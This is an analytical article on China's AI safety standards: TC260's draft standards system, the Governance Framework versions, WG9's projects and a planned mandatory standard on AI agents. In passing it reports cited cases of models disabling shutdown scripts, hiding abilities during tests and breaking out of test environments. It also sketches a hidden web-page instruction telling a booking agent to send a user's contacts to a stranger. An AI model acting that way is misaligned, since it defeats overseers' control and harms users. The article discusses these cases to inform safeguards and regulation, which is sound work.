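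By SESEC's count, TC260 had published 16 documents on AI security: 12 recommended national standards, three implementation guidelines and one technical document. It was working on eight more, including one mandatory standard, presumably the one on labeling. The total of 24 matches Concordia AI's figure for the "current and future" standards in the draft, so these seem to be documents that TC260 had already finished or started.

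If so, most of the frontier risks fall outside them. Concordia AI found approved and unfinished standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The draft had only plans for new standards on loss of control, agents and alignment (making a model act as people intend). It also had only plans for standards on test benchmarks, risk assessment, multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and guardrails (controls meant to keep a model from doing harm). The draft proposed an "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide" to address loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it.

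The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's own AI standards committee gave clearer dates. Its draft guide, released in March 2025, covered subjects including interpretability, risk classification and agent safety. Concordia AI reports that the committee planned to complete the standards in two to three years, by 2027 or 2028. These are industry standards, which rank below national ones.

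### Which plans became projects

There is no sign of a final version of the system. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opens consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)”* (2025) ends with the close of the comment period on 21 February 2025. That October, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, by Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (2025), still described the system as a draft. TC260 has since assigned WG9, its new AI working group, to propose a framework for AI security standards. WG9 discussed one at its first meeting in spring 2026, so TC260 may be replacing the 2025 draft instead of finishing it.

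Several of the planned subjects now have projects. The table matches them by title, so some of the links are loose.

| Subject planned in 2025 | Closest project since then | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | Mandatory standard on AI agent applications | Project approved, June 2026 |
| Risk assessment | Classification and grading of the security of AI applications | Draft for comment, spring 2026 |
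| Test benchmarks | Assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities | Draft for comment, spring 2026 |
| Loss of control | No separate project; the agent standard covers shutdown and human intervention | See agent safety |
| Alignment | None found | None |
| Guardrails | None found | None |
| Multimodal models | None found | None |

The last three rows could be out of date. WG9 discussed 16 proposed national standards at a second meeting on 12 and 13 May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), and their titles are not readily available. But an official remark in September suggests that guardrails, at least, still needed work 20 months after TC260 proposed its guide. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology center, said routine professional testing of guardrails was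 among the gaps China urgently had to fill.

### How the Governance Framework steers standards

TC260 has updated the Governance Framework more regularly than the standards system, releasing a new version every September during China's cybersecurity week. No version binds companies, but each has given some indication of where standards might go next.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, set out principles, risks and control measures, and divided responsibility between developers, service providers and users. Its English text is in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in it. The draft standards system followed four months after the framework.

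Version 2.0 added a method for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer present this as an early sign that TC260 was turning the framework into standards. However, TC260's needs list already included a standard on grading AI applications in April 2025, five months before version 2.0. If this is the same standard, TC260 developed it in parallel with the framework, and the needs list was an earlier sign of it than the invitation.

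TC260 also published a practice guide on AI emergencies a week after version 2.0. It helps organizations classify, grade and respond to incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. The framework had gone further on these risks, and Sheehan and Singer point to its new passages on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, on open-source models and on "circuit breakers" for AI that escapes control. Some of its countermeasures were thin. For flaws that spread from open-source models, it proposed only to assess them better.

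TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, having prepared it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, according to 网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Agents are now a category of their own. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists four groups of agent risks:

- stolen identities and excessive permissions
- errors in planning, including goals that an attacker has changed
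- compromised tools and plug-ins
- false, stolen or wrongly kept memories

A nine-page appendix, the longest of three, covers how to manage these risks. TC260 also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. The preface warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

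These changes make the 2025 standards map harder to use. The risks within the technology now include computing facilities, and agents and robots are listed separately among the risks of use. A third group covers wider effects on society, including loss of control. TC260 would have to redo the old annex before it could finalize the map. According to 央视新闻, Version 3.0 assigns government departments to complete the standards system.

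### WG9 and the work on agents

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs WG9. The group had 89 member organizations in April 2026, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC. Foreign companies can therefore see and comment on drafts before the public can. By May, more than 200 organizations were sending people to the group's meetings, Trivium China reports.

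The agenda that SESEC published for WG9's first meeting has titles for six new proposals, two fewer than SESEC's own count:

- government use of large models
- human-like AI services
- basic security of agents
- AI services that write code
- safe collections of training text
- detection of AI-generated content

None of these titles mentions alignment or loss of control. Most of them concern a product or practice that companies already know.

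TC260's 2026 work plan made agent safety one of six key priorities for AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A TC260 report on agents then proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first of the six is a basic security framework, and others cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents, and the classification of agent applications. Concordia AI found that the report was mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, though it also proposed limits on how autonomously an agent may act.

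In July 2026 TC260 published draft safety requirements for one of these subjects, how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*.

The data group has its own proposal on how agents process data. SESEC reports that the proposal would require checks while an agent is running, for example before it calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. The rules for original data would also apply to anything the agent derives from it, so a summary of a user's medical record would need the same protection as the record.

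### The mandatory standard on agents

China Mobile is leading the drafting of the mandatory standard. It would apply to agents on phones, computers and wearables, and to agents in the cloud, if they can use tools to carry out a user's request. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties under it. SESEC's summary of the draft covers these subjects:

- identifying the agent
- using system permissions and tools
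- collecting and using data
- human intervention in high-risk operations
- protecting inputs and outputs
- keeping logs and monitoring the agent
- blocking abnormal behavior and shutting down in an emergency

These might work together when, for example, a user asks an agent on a phone to book a flight. The agent identifies itself to the airline's system and opens the user's calendar, but it has no permission to read the user's messages. A web page it visits contains a hidden instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger. The input protection should catch this, and if it doesn't, the software that watches for abnormal behavior should stop the transfer. The agent asks the user to confirm before it pays. Afterwards, the operator can follow each step in the logs. SESEC's summary leaves out details that would determine how strict the standard is, such as which operations count as high-risk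 or how quickly a shutdown has to work.

No public draft of the agent standard is readily available. TC260 has to take public comments before SAC's deadline in late December 2027. If companies then get about six months to adapt, as they did with the labeling standard, the agent standard would take effect in mid-2028.

The agent standard is the only one of the 29 projects in SAC's June notice with an official English translation. The state may want foreign companies to follow it, or foreign governments to copy it. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), an article in the industry newspaper 人民邮电报, supports the second explanation because it presents the standard as a way for China to gain influence over international rules on agents. The article also describes the standard as a legal basis for supervision, testing and market access.

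Market access could mean registration, as it does for generative AI. The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (2026) writes in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* that a new national plan for digital development calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device large models and human-like services. If the CAC starts to register agents, it could test them against the standard.

### The mandatory standard on human-like services

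Concordia AI reports that the CAC regulation behind the standard on human-like AI services bans AI partners for minors. WG9's draft of the standard sets basic and enhanced requirements for data, content and risk management. SESEC reports that WG9 members debated how to prevent users from relying too much on AI, how to protect children, and how much control users should have over deleting the information an AI stores about them.

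The April 2027 target for approval looks ambitious. The standard is not among the 29 mandatory projects in SAC's June 2026 notice, though SAC may have approved the project separately. If it hadn't by that June, the drafters had at most ten months left, and only one project in the notice, on electric wheelchairs, has a deadline that short.

### Are binding rules on agents premature?

Some of the organizations involved think it is too early for a mandatory standard on agents. SESEC reports their objections that the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature, and binding rules could hold back innovation. Zhao Jingwu also observes that the industry's technical approaches, business models and division of labor are not yet settled, though he considers the security of agents a matter for all of society, not just for companies and users.

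The problem with the definition is more serious in a mandatory standard than in a recommended one, because the definition determines who has to comply. The CAC and two other government bodies have since defined agents, in a May 2026 policy document, as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. This doesn't quite match the scope of WG9's draft, which depends on whether the software can use tools to fulfill a request. The drafters will have to choose between the two, because a chatbot that looks up train times with one tool and remembers nothing might fall under the draft but not under the policy document.

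People who favor early rules emphasize the damage agents could do. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, argues that a fault in one agent could spread quickly across networks and industries, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when an agent signs a contract or exceeds its authority. According to 经济日报's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026), he wants China to speed up its rules and manage high-risk agents by grade. Grading would partly address the concern about innovation, since simple agents would have lighter duties, but SESEC's summary of the mandatory draft does not mention grades. 人民邮电报 instead responds to this concern by saying that the standard applies only to agents for the public, focuses on minimum safety requirements and leaves room for innovation.

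The technology's immaturity affects some requirements more than others. A company can keep logs or ask for confirmation before a payment with any kind of model. Testing is harder because agents can learn, change and call on other agents after release, as the engineer Wu Hequan points out in 科技日报's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). A test before launch may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves six months later. The reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts also suggest that an emergency stop should work from outside the model, whether or not the model obeys.

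In November 2026, 20 organizations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, also launched a voluntary pact on agents. Its safety measures include risk assessment, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which overlap with the subjects of the mandatory standard. That overlap makes it harder for those companies to argue that the standard's requirements are unworkable in principle, though they could still object to specific limits or tests.

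### What the shift means

Concordia AI took the 2025 draft system as a signal that TC260 intended to address frontier risks. The work on agents partly supports this reading. The agent projects cover shutdown and human intervention, which are relevant to loss of control, but they mostly deal with ordinary failures and attacks. There is still little evidence of work on alignment and guardrails beyond the 2025 plans.

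Sheehan and Singer thought Framework 2.0 could preview coming standards and possibly regulations. They expected China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster than the United States would with a similar one. The circuit breakers support their view, because the mandatory agent standard would require something very similar. But version 2.0 covered nearly 30 risks without making clear which had priority. Sheehan and Singer also note that control of political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. A risk's inclusion in the framework is therefore weak evidence that a binding standard will follow.

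China's leadership may not have decided what to do about the most severe risks. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that before Anthropic released its Mythos model in spring 2026, AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials had not made up their minds about it. That would fit with TC260 discussing deception and self-improvement in the framework without announcing standards on them.

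Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offered a more skeptical explanation in September 2025: the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding laws after its generative AI rules, and it kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates of the framework. This was already too strong, because the labeling regulation and its mandatory standard had taken effect two weeks earlier. It fits 2026 even less well, with a binding regulation on human-like services and two more mandatory standards on the way.

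Geopolitechs was right that TC260 is important to the CAC's influence, but the CAC is now also using the committee to write binding rules. The standard on agents has so far moved ahead of any dedicated regulation. As Geopolitechs notes, the May policy document emphasizes human oversight and the limits of agents' decisions, but it is not a regulation. To enforce the standard, the CAC could rely on the Cybersecurity Law or issue a regulation on agents before the standard takes effect.
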